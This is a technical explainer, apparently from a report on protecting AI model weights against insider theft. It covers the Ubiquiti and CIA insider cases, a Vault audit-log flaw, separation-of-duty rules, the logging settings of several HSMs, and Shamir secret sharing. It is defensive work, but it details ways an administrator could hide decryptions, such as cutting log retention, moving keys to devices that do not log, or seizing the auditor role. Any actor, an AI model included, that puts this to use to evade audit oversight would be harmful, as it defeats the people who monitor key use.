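Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer and cloud administrator at a networking equipment company, which The Record's *Former Ubiquiti employee charged with hacking and extorting company* identifies as Ubiquiti. According to *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, he used his administrative access to download gigabytes of confidential data in December 2020, while interviewing for a job elsewhere. He altered the company's log retention policies to conceal this and renamed session files to make his colleagues appear responsible. Wiz, a security company, reports in its incident database that he set the bucket used by CloudTrail to delete files after one day.

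Ubiquiti noticed the intrusion within weeks and told its customers on 11 January 2021. It also put Sharp on the response team. While on that team, he anonymously demanded 50 bitcoin from the company, then worth about $1.9 million. Ubiquiti refused to pay and went to the police.

*Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, explains that Sharp hid his network address behind a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes traffic through other computers. During the theft, his home internet connection went down for a while, which exposed his real address. The Record's *Feds get guilty plea in Ubiquiti data extortion case* reports that a log captured the address as he was copying code repositories. Investigators also had payment records showing that he had bought the VPN subscription in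 July 2020. The FBI searched his home on 24 March 2021, about three months after the theft. He pleaded guilty in February 2023 and was sentenced to six years in prison that May.

Sharp's job already gave him access to both the data and the log settings, so he did not need to escalate his permissions. A retention lock in compliance mode would have made his one-day retention rule ineffective. But even an intact log would have shown mostly the VPN's IP addresses, and the investigators were lucky that his connection failed and exposed his own. Ubiquiti's other mistake, letting Sharp help to run the investigation, is easier to avoid. Until a company knows who was behind an intrusion, nobody who administers the affected systems should have that role.

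### Joshua Schulte

Joshua Schulte wrote software for the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which carries out hacking operations abroad, and for a time he helped administer its development servers. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, reports in *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* that in April 2016 he used his administrator powers to restore his access to a project from which the agency had removed him. His superiors found out, warned him and took administrator privileges away from the developers. But Schulte had already secretly opened an administrator session on one of the servers, and it stayed open.

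On 20 April, after his colleagues had left the office, he used it to:

- restore the privileges he had lost;
- break into the backups and copy the center's entire archive of hacking tools;
- return the network to its earlier state;
- delete hundreds of log files.

Schulte sent the archive to WikiLeaks, which began to publish from it on 7 March 2017, ten and a half months after the theft. The CIA learned of its loss only then. The FBI interviewed Schulte and searched his apartment the same month. A jury convicted him of espionage and computer hacking in July 2022. Reuters' *Ex-CIA employee's conviction in big secrets leak is largely upheld* (2023) reports that a judge later threw out an obstruction charge but left most of the verdict in place. In February 2024 Schulte received 40 years in prison for these and other crimes, including possessing child sexual abuse material.

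The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) states that the agency's development network had no monitoring of user activity and no robust auditing of its servers, and that users shared administrator passwords. The CIA could estimate only that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, a range that would cover the weights of most large AI models. If a hostile state had received the files and kept quiet, the report concludes, "we might still be unaware of the loss". The report is public because prosecutors used a redacted version as evidence in court. Senator Wyden then obtained that version from the Department of Justice, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

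Some of these failures have direct remedies. When a company withdraws an administrator's privileges, it also has to end every session that the administrator has open. A copy of the log files should have been on a machine that Schulte could not administer. The delay also matters when choosing a retention period, because a 90-day record, such as Event history, would have expired more than seven months before WikiLeaks published anything. AWS's sample event data stores keep events for either 90 days or seven years. The longer period is better for model weights, because a thief who stole them for private use would have no reason to announce it.

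### The Vault flaw of 2025

Sharp and Schulte interfered with records to hide what they had done with other permissions. In 2025, researchers found that control of the record could also give an administrator further powers. Many companies run HashiCorp's Vault program on their own servers to store passwords and keys and to encrypt data for other programs. Its audit log covers every request, and its administrators decide where the log goes and, to some extent, what each line looks like.

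HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2025-14* (2025) discloses a flaw in this arrangement, CVE-2025-6000. An administrator who could change the audit settings at Vault's top level could use the logging function to write their own files to the server and, if the server allowed add-on programs, make it run those files. Yarden Porat of Cyata Security reported the flaw, which affected Vault versions 0.8.0 (2017) to 1.20.0.

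Someone who can run code on the server may well be able to reach the keys that Vault holds in memory. A company might have given a member of its logging staff control of only the audit settings, believing that this person could never decrypt anything. A calculation of that person's reachable permissions would have missed the risk, because nobody yet knew that control of the audit settings could give access to the keys. Such a calculation relies on the software behaving as its makers describe.

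INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6000* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.1 out of 10, which counts as critical. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6000* rates it one step lower, as important, because the attacker must already be a privileged user and the attack is complex. The privilege requirement is no reason for a lower rating where the threat is a compromised or coerced administrator, who already has that privilege, though it is a fair one for a company that mainly fears outsiders.

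HashiCorp fixed the flaw in version 1.20.1 and in updates to older versions of its paid edition. Administrators can no longer send the log to the directory that holds add-on programs, and they can put their own text at the start of each log line only if someone enables that option in the server's configuration. HashiCorp's hosted version was not exploitable, because its customers work in a restricted area beneath the top level and never receive the permission the attack required.

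## Separating roles and separating people under FIPS 140-3

Nickolas Sharp could copy Ubiquiti's data and also decide how long the company kept its logs. A company might try to prevent this with role separation, which puts the two powers in different roles. That helps only if different people hold the roles, which separation of duty requires. The US standard FIPS 140-3 has detailed requirements for roles but hardly any for people, so one person can hold every role on a validated HSM.

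### From two keys to an exact rule

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists "separation of privilege" among its design principles for secure systems. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because the owner can give the keys to different people, programs or organisations. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command.

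Clark and Wilson's *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) adapted accounting practices into rules for computer systems. When a company buys goods, for example, one employee places the order, another records the delivery and another approves the payment, so an employee who wants the company to pay for goods that never arrived needs an accomplice. Under one of the paper's rules, whoever decides who may run a program must not have the right to run it themselves. AWS's default key policy enforces no rule like this. Clark and Wilson also wanted programs that change important data to record their actions in a log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

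Li, Tripunitara and Bizri gave the idea an exact form in *On Mutually Exclusive Roles and Separation-of-Duty* (2007). Let S be the set of permissions that a sensitive task requires, and let A(u) be the permissions that person u holds. A separation-of-duty rule consists of S and a number k. A company satisfies the rule if no group of fewer than k people holds all of S between them. In symbols, for every group X with fewer than k members:

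S ⊈ ⋃ A(u), taken over all u in X

The smallest useful value of k is 2, which means nobody can do the task alone. There is no point in setting k higher than the number of permissions in S, because one person per permission is always enough to do the task.

Li and colleagues proved that checking such rules is coNP-complete. Roughly, this means that a violation is easy to confirm once found, but nobody knows a method that can quickly rule out violations in every case. The difficulty comes from the set cover problem, in which the goal is to cover a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible. Here the items are permissions, and each set contains one person's permissions.

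How much this matters in practice depends on k. If a company has 200 employees and sets k at 5, a reviewer who tried every possibility would have to examine all of the roughly 65 million groups of four. If k is 2, the reviewer only has to examine each of the 200 employees separately.

Many companies declare certain roles mutually exclusive instead of checking the rule directly. For example, they may forbid anyone to hold both the key manager's role and the log manager's. Li and colleagues showed that it is quick to check whether anyone violates such a ban. But determining whether a set of bans guarantees separation of duty is again coNP-complete. A company could fully enforce the ban in this example and still have a "platform engineer" role that includes the permissions of both roles.

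### Applying the rule to decryption and audit control

For model weights, k should be at least 2, so that no single person can both decrypt with the key K and control the record of decryptions. The reviewer has to use reachable permissions for A(u). Otherwise, a key administrator who isn't in the key policy but could add themselves to it would pass the check.

On AWS, any one of eight permissions is enough to weaken the audit record, so a company needs eight rules, each pairing decryption with one of those permissions. If it put all nine permissions into a single set S, only a person who held all nine would violate the rule, and someone who could decrypt and halt the trail would pass. For 200 employees, the eight rules require 1,600 checks, which a script can do in moments once it has everyone's reachable permissions.

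The rule must also be applied to each person, although access systems assign permissions to accounts. If an engineer has an ordinary account and an emergency account, A(u) must include the permissions of both. It must also include the permissions of any deployment script whose behavior the engineer can change, and any permissions held temporarily. If the log manager covers for the key manager during a two-week holiday, no role has changed, but for those two weeks one person can decrypt the weights and hide it.

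A company that satisfies all eight rules may still have an employee who can decrypt the weights without anyone else's help. The rules only ensure that this employee cannot also remove the evidence. To stop any one employee from decrypting the weights alone, the company needs dual control over decryption.

### Roles and authentication in FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), is a short document that takes its technical requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, *Information technology — Security techniques — Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2012). A module can be an HSM, a chip or a piece of software. The requirements cover eleven areas, such as physical security and self-tests, at four levels of increasing strictness.

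FIPS 140-3 requires only one role, the crypto officer, who initialises and manages the module. The previous version, FIPS 140-2, also required a user role. *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements* (2020), by the testing laboratory atsec, notes that this role is now optional. Some vendors voluntarily add an auditor role.

The requirements that bear on a dishonest administrator of an HSM are these:

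| Level | How operators authenticate | Log of key use | Split knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No authentication required | Not required | Not required |
| 2 | By role | Not required | Not required |
| 3 | By individual identity | Not required | Only for keys that enter or leave unencrypted |
| 4 | By individual identity, with more than one factor | Not required | As at Level 3, with multi-factor authentication |

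At Level 2, the module checks that an operator may take on a role but does not have to identify the operator, so all the crypto officers could share one password. Level 3 requires the module to identify each operator individually. Separation of duty depends on this, because a module that cannot tell two people apart cannot keep their powers separate. But identifying operators does not limit how many roles each of them may have.

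NIST's *Revised Draft Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2009), an earlier version of FIPS 140-3 that never took effect, explicitly allows a single operator to assume multiple roles, as FIPS 140-2 did. If several operators use the module at once, the draft requires the module to keep their roles separate internally, which protects one session from another.

The final version does not appear to have reversed this. NIST describes the major changes in FIPS 140-3 as limited to non-invasive attacks, such as working out a key from a device's power consumption. atsec's much longer list of differences contains no ban on holding several roles. The closest item is a rule that an operator cannot enter the crypto officer state from another role. This prevents a user's session from becoming an officer's session, but the same person could presumably log out and log in again as crypto officer.

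NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2025) lists changes to its guidance on interpreting the standard. They include several revisions to the guidance on authorised roles and a new item on who replaces default passwords. None of the changes listed up to September 2025 requires different people to hold different roles.

### Where the standard requires a log

FIPS 140-3 contains auditing requirements in the area called "operational environment", which covers the computer and operating system that a module runs on. These requirements apply when the module is software on a machine where people can install other programs. The 2009 draft states that this area does not apply to hardware modules.

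atsec's count of the final requirements fits this reading. It shows 28 items in this area at Level 2 and none at Levels 3 and 4, whereas FIPS 140-2 had 20 at each of those two levels. The only log that atsec mentions among the new requirements for Levels 3 and 4 is a record of the module's most recent error. An investigator trying to find out who decrypted the weights would learn nothing from it.

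The 2009 draft would have gone slightly further by requiring Level 3 and 4 modules to record attempts to use a trusted channel, a protected connection between the operator and the module. atsec's summary of the final rules for trusted channels does not include this requirement. Such a record would have shown that someone had connected, but not necessarily what they decrypted.

Even for software modules, the draft's audit rules offer little protection against administrators. The operating system has to prevent operators in the user role from altering audit data, but NIST did not extend this requirement to crypto officers. The draft also lists "audit functions" next to cryptographic keys among the things crypto officers manage. The newest edition of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Security requirements for cryptographic modules*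 (2025), similarly gives key management and auditing as examples of a crypto officer's work. A vendor may divide the work differently, since these are only examples, but giving one role control of both the keys and the log closely follows the definition.

### Where it requires split knowledge

The 2009 draft requires anyone moving a secret key into or out of a Level 3 module to either encrypt it or use split knowledge, in which no single person holds the whole key. atsec confirms that the final version requires a trusted channel for split-knowledge procedures at Levels 3 and 4, and adds multi-factor authentication at Level 4. An HSM that exports keys only in encrypted form does not need split knowledge.

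This is the closest FIPS 140-3 comes to dual control. It protects the key-encryption key K from an administrator who tries to export it, but it does not protect the weights from one who asks the HSM to decrypt the wrapped data key, because a general decryption command treats the data key as ordinary data.

Two other provisions resemble dual control but have a different purpose. If a module can output unencrypted data or perform cryptographic operations without an operator's request, the standard requires two independent actions to switch on each capability. According to the 2009 draft, the requirement for unencrypted output prevents a single error from exposing data. The actions take place inside the module, and the draft does not require two people.

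An HSM that can operate without a request from an operator is convenient for a company whose servers load models at any hour. With such an HSM, an administrator may need to be present only once, to configure it.

### A Level 3 HSM that gained an auditor later

Every validated module has a public security policy, in which the vendor describes its roles and the rules under which it operates. Kancharla (2021), in *NITROXIII CNN35XX-NFBE HSM Family Security Policy*, documents a family of HSMs made by the chip company Marvell, at Level 3 of FIPS 140-2. Its revision history shows how little the standard demands:

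- In June 2019, the company submitted the HSM to the validation programme with the first build of its version 3.4 firmware.
- In November 2019, it updated the policy for a later build, which introduced an "Audit Officer" role and fixed some bugs.
- In May 2020, it revised the policy again to address the programme's comments.

The company therefore seems to have submitted the HSM for Level 3 validation without an audit officer. It added the role six months before the revision that mentions the programme's comments, so adding it was probably a product decision and not a condition of the certificate. Kancharla's policy falls under the older standard, but FIPS 140-3 does not require an auditor either.

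The additional role is an improvement, but the customer still has to appoint a second person to it. An HSM authenticates accounts, so if one administrator knows the passwords of both the crypto officer and the audit officer, the device will accept both logins, and each will look legitimate. The same applies to split knowledge if one person has two accounts and both parts of the key.

### Old certificates and a new edition

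NIST scheduled the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to its Historical list in September 2026. That date has passed, and NIST states that buyers should not use the Historical list for procurement decisions, so a company buying an HSM now should look for a FIPS 140-3 certificate. HSMs that a company already owns work as before, and agencies may decide for themselves whether to accept the risk of keeping them. Vendors have been replacing their older documents. For example, the current FIPS 140-3 policy for Marvell's newer LS2 family is dated 19 August 2026 (Marvell, 2026).

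ISO/IEC published the third edition of the international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, in February 2025 and withdrew the 2012 edition. The same month, it published the matching test requirements, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Test requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025).

It is unclear whether FIPS 140-3 now follows the new edition. NIST based the standard on the 2012 edition, as corrected in 2015, but also wrote that the latest edition of the referenced documents applies. Laboratories still test against numbered requirements drawn from the older edition, and NIST did not mention a switch in its guidance announcements from April and September 2025. Until NIST announces one, a buyer should assume that a FIPS 140-3 certificate refers to the 2012 requirements.

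### Standards that govern organisations

Standards for organisations can require what a standard for devices leaves out. SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, includes several that are relevant to key administrators. NIST also publishes baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact.

| Control | What the organisation must do | Baselines that include it |
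|---|---|---|
| AC-5, separation of duties | Identify duties that need separating, and set access permissions to match | Moderate, high |
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Require two people's approval for commands or actions that it chooses | None |
| AU-9(4), access by a subset of privileged users | Let only chosen privileged users or roles manage audit logging | Moderate, high |
| AU-9(5), dual authorization | Require two people's approval to move or delete audit information that it chooses | None |
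| IA-7, cryptographic module authentication | Authenticate operators to modules as laws and standards require | Low, moderate, high |

csf.tools' *IA-7*, a copy of NIST's control on authentication to cryptographic modules, lists the control in all three baselines. Even the high baseline does not include the dual-control requirements in AC-3(2) and AU-9(5), so an organisation that adopts it without additions does not have to require two people for the actions they cover.

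AC-5, the source of NIST's advice to assign access control and audit functions to different people, comes closest to the formal rule with k equal to 2. But the organisation chooses which duties to separate, so it could satisfy an assessor by separating software development from operations while one team controls both the keys and the logs. AU-9(4) has a similar weakness, because the chosen subset of privileged users may include a key administrator.

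AU-9(5) might have stopped Sharp if Ubiquiti had treated a shorter retention period as deletion. It would not stop an administrator from halting a trail or filtering their own decryptions out of it, since neither action moves or deletes an existing record. To cover these actions, an organisation has to include changes to the audit configuration among the commands that need dual authorization under AC-3(2). It should also include changes to K's policy.

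Part 1 of NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2020) recommends that organisations be able to identify who used a key, when, and what data it protected. *A Framework for Designing Cryptographic Key Management Systems* (2013), also from NIST, requires designers to specify which functions need several people and how many people each one needs. The framework leaves those choices to the designers, so a design that lets one person perform every function can still comply if it says so in writing, where a reviewer can see the gap.

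The payment-card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, is stricter, but only when staff handle unencrypted keys by hand. It then requires both split knowledge and dual control, according to the copy of the requirement on myctrl.tools. Cutting a key in half doesn't count as split knowledge, because each half would reveal part of the key. The requirement would apply when staff type K into a new HSM, but not when a server, or someone impersonating one, requests decryption.

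EN 419 221-5 (2018) is a European standard for HSMs used in services such as electronic signatures. It is a protection profile, a set of requirements against which laboratories evaluate products under an international scheme called the Common Criteria. Like FIPS 140-3, it applies to devices, but it asks more of them in three respects:

- The HSM must record security-relevant events and protect the records against alteration and deletion. The profile assumes that an auditor at the organisation collects and reviews them.
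- Restoring the HSM from a backup requires at least two administrators. This matters because someone who could restore a backup alone might be able to set up a second HSM with the same keys, away from the first one's log.
- If a key is assigned to a particular user, an administrator cannot replace the credential that authorises its use.

The last of these requirements addresses administrators who give themselves the power to decrypt. If the key for the weights had this protection and only the model server held the credential, a key administrator could not simply appoint themselves as a user. The profile still does not require two people for each use of a key, and it relies on the organisation to find an auditor who is not also an administrator.

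### Level 3 certificates and insiders

A buyer can take a Level 3 certificate as some evidence that an HSM protects keys against insiders. Under the 2009 draft, a Level 3 device with a removable cover has to erase its unencrypted secrets as soon as someone opens the cover, which hinders a dishonest technician in a data centre. If there is a log, individual authentication makes it possible to record who was responsible. According to atsec, the module has to enforce its authentication rules itself rather than rely on written procedures. Together with the restrictions on exporting keys, these measures make it difficult for any one person to steal K.

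A Level 3 certificate offers no assurance against an administrator who can obtain permission to decrypt, because Level 3 does not require a second person to approve the decryption or a log to record it.

The validation process would not detect the problem either. NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream*, a page on automating validation, sorts the evidence into vendor documents, source code and tests of the module itself. None of it concerns the customer's staff. In a cloud, the IAM policies and audit trails are also outside the HSM, so an administrator can change both without touching anything the laboratory examined.

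Defenders of the standard can reply that it was written for modules and leaves staffing to the organisations that use them. FIPS 140-3 states that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure" and makes the organisation that operates the module responsible for any remaining risk. Its examples of adversaries are hackers, political activists and economic competitors, with no mention of employees. ISO/IEC also warns that technical controls are only as effective as the policies and procedures around them.

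The reply is fair on staffing. A laboratory cannot inspect the staff of customers who have not bought the device yet. The standard also has to cover software libraries and single chips, where requiring two administrators would often make no sense.

FIPS 140-3 could require a Level 3 HSM to offer a protected log and the option of dual control, and still let customers decide who uses them. EN 419 221-5 already requires the log, and it requires dual control for restoring backups. For now, a company has to read the HSM's security policy to learn whether it has these features, then check its own staff list to see whether different people hold the roles.

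## Auditor roles inside hardware security modules

Under FIPS 140-3, vendors decide who controls an HSM's log. Thales gives that control to a separate auditor on its Luna HSMs. When customers first set up their keys on Entrust's nShield HSMs, they choose whether to log, and nobody can change the choice later. On Yubico's YubiHSM 2, administrators can change the logging setting unless they have made it permanent. All three vendors sign or chain the log entries so that a reviewer can detect tampering.

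These designs matter most to companies that run their own HSMs, because customers of a cloud key service depend on the cloud's audit settings instead.

### The auditor on Thales Luna

A Luna network HSM is a cryptographic module inside a larger appliance, and the auditor needs a login for each. Thales' *Audit Logging* explains that the appliance has an "audit" account limited to logging commands, and that only someone logged in to this account can use the audit role on the HSM. The appliance's administrators cannot run the logging commands. Once the audit role exists, the security officer, who administers the HSM, cannot change what the HSM logs, and the auditor cannot administer the HSM.

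The audit account and the audit role are both off by default, so none of this applies until someone sets them up. According to Thales' *Configuring and Using Audit Logging*, an administrator enables the account, which has a published default password. The auditor then logs in, chooses a new password and creates the audit role on the HSM. The security officer does not have to be present or agree. This is sensible, because a security officer who could veto the auditor could avoid oversight indefinitely. On another Thales product, the ProtectServer, creating an auditor does require the security officer's PIN, according to the command reference *audit audit*.

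Thales advises customers to create the auditor as soon as they switch on a Luna HSM for production, then configure the log, and only then create the security officer. This order lets the log cover everything the security officer does.

### What Luna logs

By default, the HSM logs only critical events, such as tampering, erasure of its contents, and the creation of a security officer or an auditor. The log therefore contains no decryptions until the auditor turns on logging of key use. Other categories that are off by default include logins and the creation and deletion of keys. For each category, the auditor can log successes, failures or both.

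Thales suggests two ways to reduce the volume, and both would be mistakes for a key that protects model weights:

- Logging only the first use of each key. Thales prefers this unless a company has to record every use. For the key-encryption key K, the first use would probably be a server loading the model soon after installation. A theft a year later would leave no entry.
- Logging only failures. Thales suggests this for applications that create large numbers of keys. A thief who has permission to decrypt would succeed, so this log would not contain the theft either.

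The auditor should therefore log every successful use of K. Thales warns that heavy logging slows the HSM down, but with envelope encryption a server uses K only once each time it loads the model. Other applications on the same HSM could produce far more log entries, which is a reason to give K its own HSM.

### One person with both roles

An administrator who installs a Luna HSM alone can enable the audit account, log in with the default password, create the auditor and then create the security officer. The HSM will then accept both logins from the same person, even though Thales tells customers to keep the auditor's password from the security officer.

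The mistake is hard to reverse without the administrator's help. A new auditor needs the existing credential, because recreating the role requires a factory reset, which erases the keys. If the administrator hands over the role, the new auditor should immediately change the passwords for the appliance account and the HSM. Some Luna HSMs use a physical key instead of an HSM password, and the new auditor should replace that too.

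An HSM without an auditor has a similar problem, because an administrator who wanted to decrypt the weights unseen could take the role first. The HSM always logs the creation of an auditor, but the entry stays inside the HSM until an auditor configures the log, so the administrator who took the role would be the first person able to read it. A company can check the HSM's status display in minutes to see whether the role exists, but it then has to find out who holds the auditor credential.

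The auditor should not hold the security officer's role or any of the separate roles that Thales gives the partition holding K. The company can also split the auditor's credential among several people.

A factory reset removes the auditor and the log settings, but reinitialising the HSM leaves both in place. According to an older edition of Thales' instructions, *Resetting the Luna Network HSM to Factory Condition*, only the security officer can perform a factory reset. The current procedure, in *Resetting the Luna Network HSM 7 to Factory Condition*, requires a serial connection to the appliance, but its steps include no security officer login.

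Resetting an HSM to remove its auditor is easy to notice, because the model servers cannot use K until someone restores it. Log files from before the reset also survive until someone clears them separately. The danger is greater if the same person can restore K from a backup, because they could then appoint themselves auditor of the restored HSM. Anyone who can reset an HSM should therefore not be able to restore its keys.

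### Entrust's Security Worlds

Entrust groups keys into domains called Security Worlds. A set of administrator smart cards controls each Security World, which can include one or more nShield HSMs. Entrust's *Creating and managing a Security World* explains that the encrypted keys are in files on ordinary computers, so an HSM can use them only after someone loads the Security World's secrets into it.

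Customers decide whether to enable audit logging when they create a Security World. According to Entrust's *Audit Logging*, the decision lasts for the Security World's lifetime, and every HSM that joins a Security World with logging enabled starts logging. The only way to stop logging on an HSM is to reinitialise it, which removes it from the Security World.

A company that created its Security World without logging also cannot turn it on later, even if every administrator agrees. It has to create a new Security World and move its keys there. Entrust made logging the default in version 13.9 of its software, so companies with older Security Worlds are the most likely to have this problem.

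Entrust's *Remove modules and delete Security Worlds* states that erasing an HSM does not require the administrator cards. Erasing some models requires administrator rights on the host computer, and someone can erase a network model from its front-panel menu. One person can therefore end the logging on an HSM, but K then stops working there. Loading the Security World again requires the administrator cards and restores the logging.

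Log entries still on the HSM are at greater risk, because Entrust warns that they may be impossible to obtain after an erasure. A company should continuously copy the log to a computer that the HSM's administrators do not control.

### Decryptions missing from the nShield log

An nShield HSM may keep no record of who decrypted the weights, even with logging on. Entrust's *Audit*, part of its security manual, explains that by default the log covers startup, setup and the presentation of credentials, but not all use of keys. The HSM logs a decryption only if the key has a usage-logging flag, which the person creating the key can set.

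Entrust also has a stricter mode for customers who must comply with EN 419 221-5, the European standard that requires HSMs to record security-relevant events. In this mode, the HSM always logs the creation of keys and changes to their access rules. But according to Entrust's list of logged commands, whether the HSM logs decryption still depends on the flag.

The flag is part of a key's access rules, which can contain several groups of permissions. When someone asks to decrypt, the HSM checks for the flag only in the group that authorises the request. Entrust's standard tool for creating keys puts the flag in every group. A key made with other software could log decryption under one group but not another, so a reviewer has to read every group. The reviewer should also check who can change the access rules, since Entrust's sample key includes permissions for expanding and reducing them.

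Entrust recommends usage logging for valuable keys that are seldom used, such as a certificate authority's top-level key, and K is a similar case.

Administrators can move a key somewhere with weaker logging. Entrust's *Key migration* describes a tool that transfers keys from one Security World to another, using administrator cards from both. If the destination has no audit logging, the tool removes the usage-logging flag from the keys. If the destination has audit logging, the person running the tool chooses whether to log the use of the transferred keys.

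Someone who created the destination would already have its cards, so the protection comes from the original Security World's cards. No single person should be able to collect enough of those. A company can also rule out this transfer by making K "non-recoverable" when it creates the key, but that makes it easier to lose K for good.

### The YubiHSM 2

Yubico's *Set Command Audit Option* describes three settings for each type of command: not logged, logged, and permanently logged. The permanent setting lasts until a factory reset. Yubico's *Core Concepts* lists separate permissions for changing the device's options and for reading its log. Anyone with permission to change the options can turn logging off unless it is permanent, in which case even the person who made it permanent can't turn it off.

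Yubico's documentation is inconsistent about whether logging is on by default. *Set Command Audit Option* states that it is off, whereas *Logging and Logs* states that it is on for all operations. A firmware change probably explains the difference, since a comment in Yubico's test code says that command logging has been off by default since version 2.3.1. A company should check the setting on each device it owns.

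Even with permanent logging, the record of a theft can be lost, because the log holds only 62 entries. When it is full, each new entry overwrites the oldest, so the record would disappear after at most 62 more logged commands. Yubico's second option, "force audit", prevents this by making the device refuse any command it cannot log until someone collects the existing entries. Customers can make this option permanent too, and a company protecting model weights needs both options. If its servers loaded a model once a minute, a program would have to collect the log at least once an hour.

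A factory reset removes the permanent settings, but it also destroys every key the customer has stored, according to Yubico's *Reset YubiHSM to Factory Settings*. A reset requires either a specific permission or about ten seconds of physical access to the device. But Yubico lets customers mark a key as exportable in encrypted form. An administrator might be able to move K to a second YubiHSM that logs nothing, because the permanent setting applies to the device and not to the key. K should therefore be exportable only if the company also controls where it can go.

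Yubico (2026) announced in June that the FIPS version of the device had received a FIPS 140-3 certificate. The standard does not require a log of key use, so a buyer still has to check both options.

### A guarded setting or a fixed one

| | Luna with an auditor | nShield with logging on | YubiHSM 2 with both options permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the log settings | The auditor | Nobody within the Security World, though each key has its own flag | Nobody |
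| Are decryptions logged by default? | No | No | Not since firmware 2.3.1 |
| When the log is full | Nearly all operations stop | Network models may refuse certain commands | Commands that the device cannot log fail |
| Correcting a bad setting | The auditor changes it | Create a new Security World and move the keys | Reset the device and restore the keys |

When another role controls the logging setting, its security depends on the person in that role. If the Luna auditor helps a thief, or a thief takes over the auditor's logins, the HSM will accept a change that hides decryptions. With a fixed setting, nobody in the company has permission to turn off logging, so an attacker can't force an administrator to turn it off and decrypt in secret. The fixed setting is therefore better for protecting model weights against a coerced administrator, as long as no single person can move K to a device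 without logging.

A Luna auditor who chose the wrong events to log can correct the mistake without touching the keys. But if the company loses the auditor's credential, the log settings can't be changed until a factory reset. Thales reduces the risk of accidentally locking the auditor out by imposing only a 30-second delay after three wrong passwords, whereas three wrong security officer passwords erase the HSM. This also gives someone guessing the auditor's password more attempts, so the password should be long and random.

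All three vendors accept that a full log can interrupt service, because an HSM that kept working would perform operations without recording them. A Luna HSM's memory holds roughly 200,000 log entries. If entries failed to transfer to the appliance while servers made one logged decryption per second, the memory would fill in a little over two days. The HSM would then allow little except clearing the log, changing its settings or performing a factory reset.

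nShield's default settings can lead to an interruption. New Security Worlds log by default, but according to Entrust's *nShield Audit Log Service*, the log collection program starts with an empty list of HSMs. Until someone fills in the list, network models keep accumulating entries and may run out of disk space.

Anyone with administrator rights on the collecting computer can also edit this list, so locking the setting inside the HSM doesn't lock where the log goes. Entrust warns that if two computers collect from the same HSM, each receives only part of the log. The entries are numbered, so a defender who checks for gaps can notice that some went elsewhere.

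An interruption would stop the company from starting new servers or replacing failed ones. It would not immediately take a model offline, because servers that have already loaded the weights no longer need K. On Luna, recovery takes both roles, because the auditor has to clear the full log before an administrator restarts a service on the appliance. Both have to be reachable at night, and giving both logins to one on-call engineer would undo the separation of roles.

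## How dual control, split knowledge and quorum authentication work

Even when a company puts different people in charge of the keys and the log, each can still do their own job alone. Dual control, split knowledge and quorum authentication all involve more than one person in a single operation. Vendors often use the terms loosely, but a company can have one without the others.

Dual control requires at least two people to take part in an operation. For example, a company's deployment software might accept a change to a key policy only after one engineer submits it and another approves it. Each engineer has a complete login, and they share no secret.

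Split knowledge divides a secret so that no single holder can learn or use the whole. Suppose two technicians each bring one component of the key-encryption key K to a new HSM, which combines them internally. Neither technician ever knows K. But once K is in the HSM, a server can request a decryption without either technician present, so the company has split knowledge of K without dual control over its later use. Thales' *Multifactor Quorum Authentication* describes a similar case on the Luna HSM. Several people together hold the login secret of the role that uses the keys, but after they log in, a feature called activation lets applications use those keys with an ordinary password.

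A quorum sets how many members of a group must take part, such as any three of five named people. It can apply to approvals or to the parts of a secret. Thales lists its quorum feature under "Dual Control" and also calls it split-knowledge secret sharing, so a buyer can't tell from the label whether the quorum must approve each decryption or only the login.

### Shamir's secret sharing

If either technician loses a component, nobody can rebuild K from the other one. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) showed how to divide a secret into n parts, called shares, so that any k of them recover it and fewer than k reveal nothing about it. George Blakley published a different method the same year.

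Shamir's method works for a 2-of-3 scheme because two points determine a straight line but one point does not. Whoever divides the secret draws a line that starts at the secret and has a random slope, then gives each of the three holders a different point on it.

The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number. With the prime 17, every result is between 0 and 16. Let the secret be 11 and the random slope 5:

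f(x) = 11 + 5x (mod 17)

| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 + 5 = 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 11 + 10 = 21 | 4 |
| 3 | 11 + 15 = 26 | 9 |

Suppose holders 1 and 3 meet. They know their own numbers and shares, but not the secret s or the slope a:

s + a = 16

s + 3a = 9

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2a = −7, which is the same as 10 modulo 17. So a = 5 and s = 16 − 5 = 11. Any other pair would get the same answer.

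Without another share, Holder 1 knows only that s + a = 16. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the slope was random, so the share does not make any secret more likely than another, however much computing power the holder has. The modulus has to be prime so that the holders can always divide, and a real system uses a far larger field than this one.

For a larger quorum, the line becomes a curve with k − 1 random coefficients:

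f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod q)

Any k points determine the curve, and k − 1 points leave every secret possible. If the holders have the points (xᵢ, yᵢ), they recover the secret with this formula, in which the product runs over all the other holders j:

s = Σ yᵢ · Π xⱼ / (xⱼ − xᵢ) (mod q)

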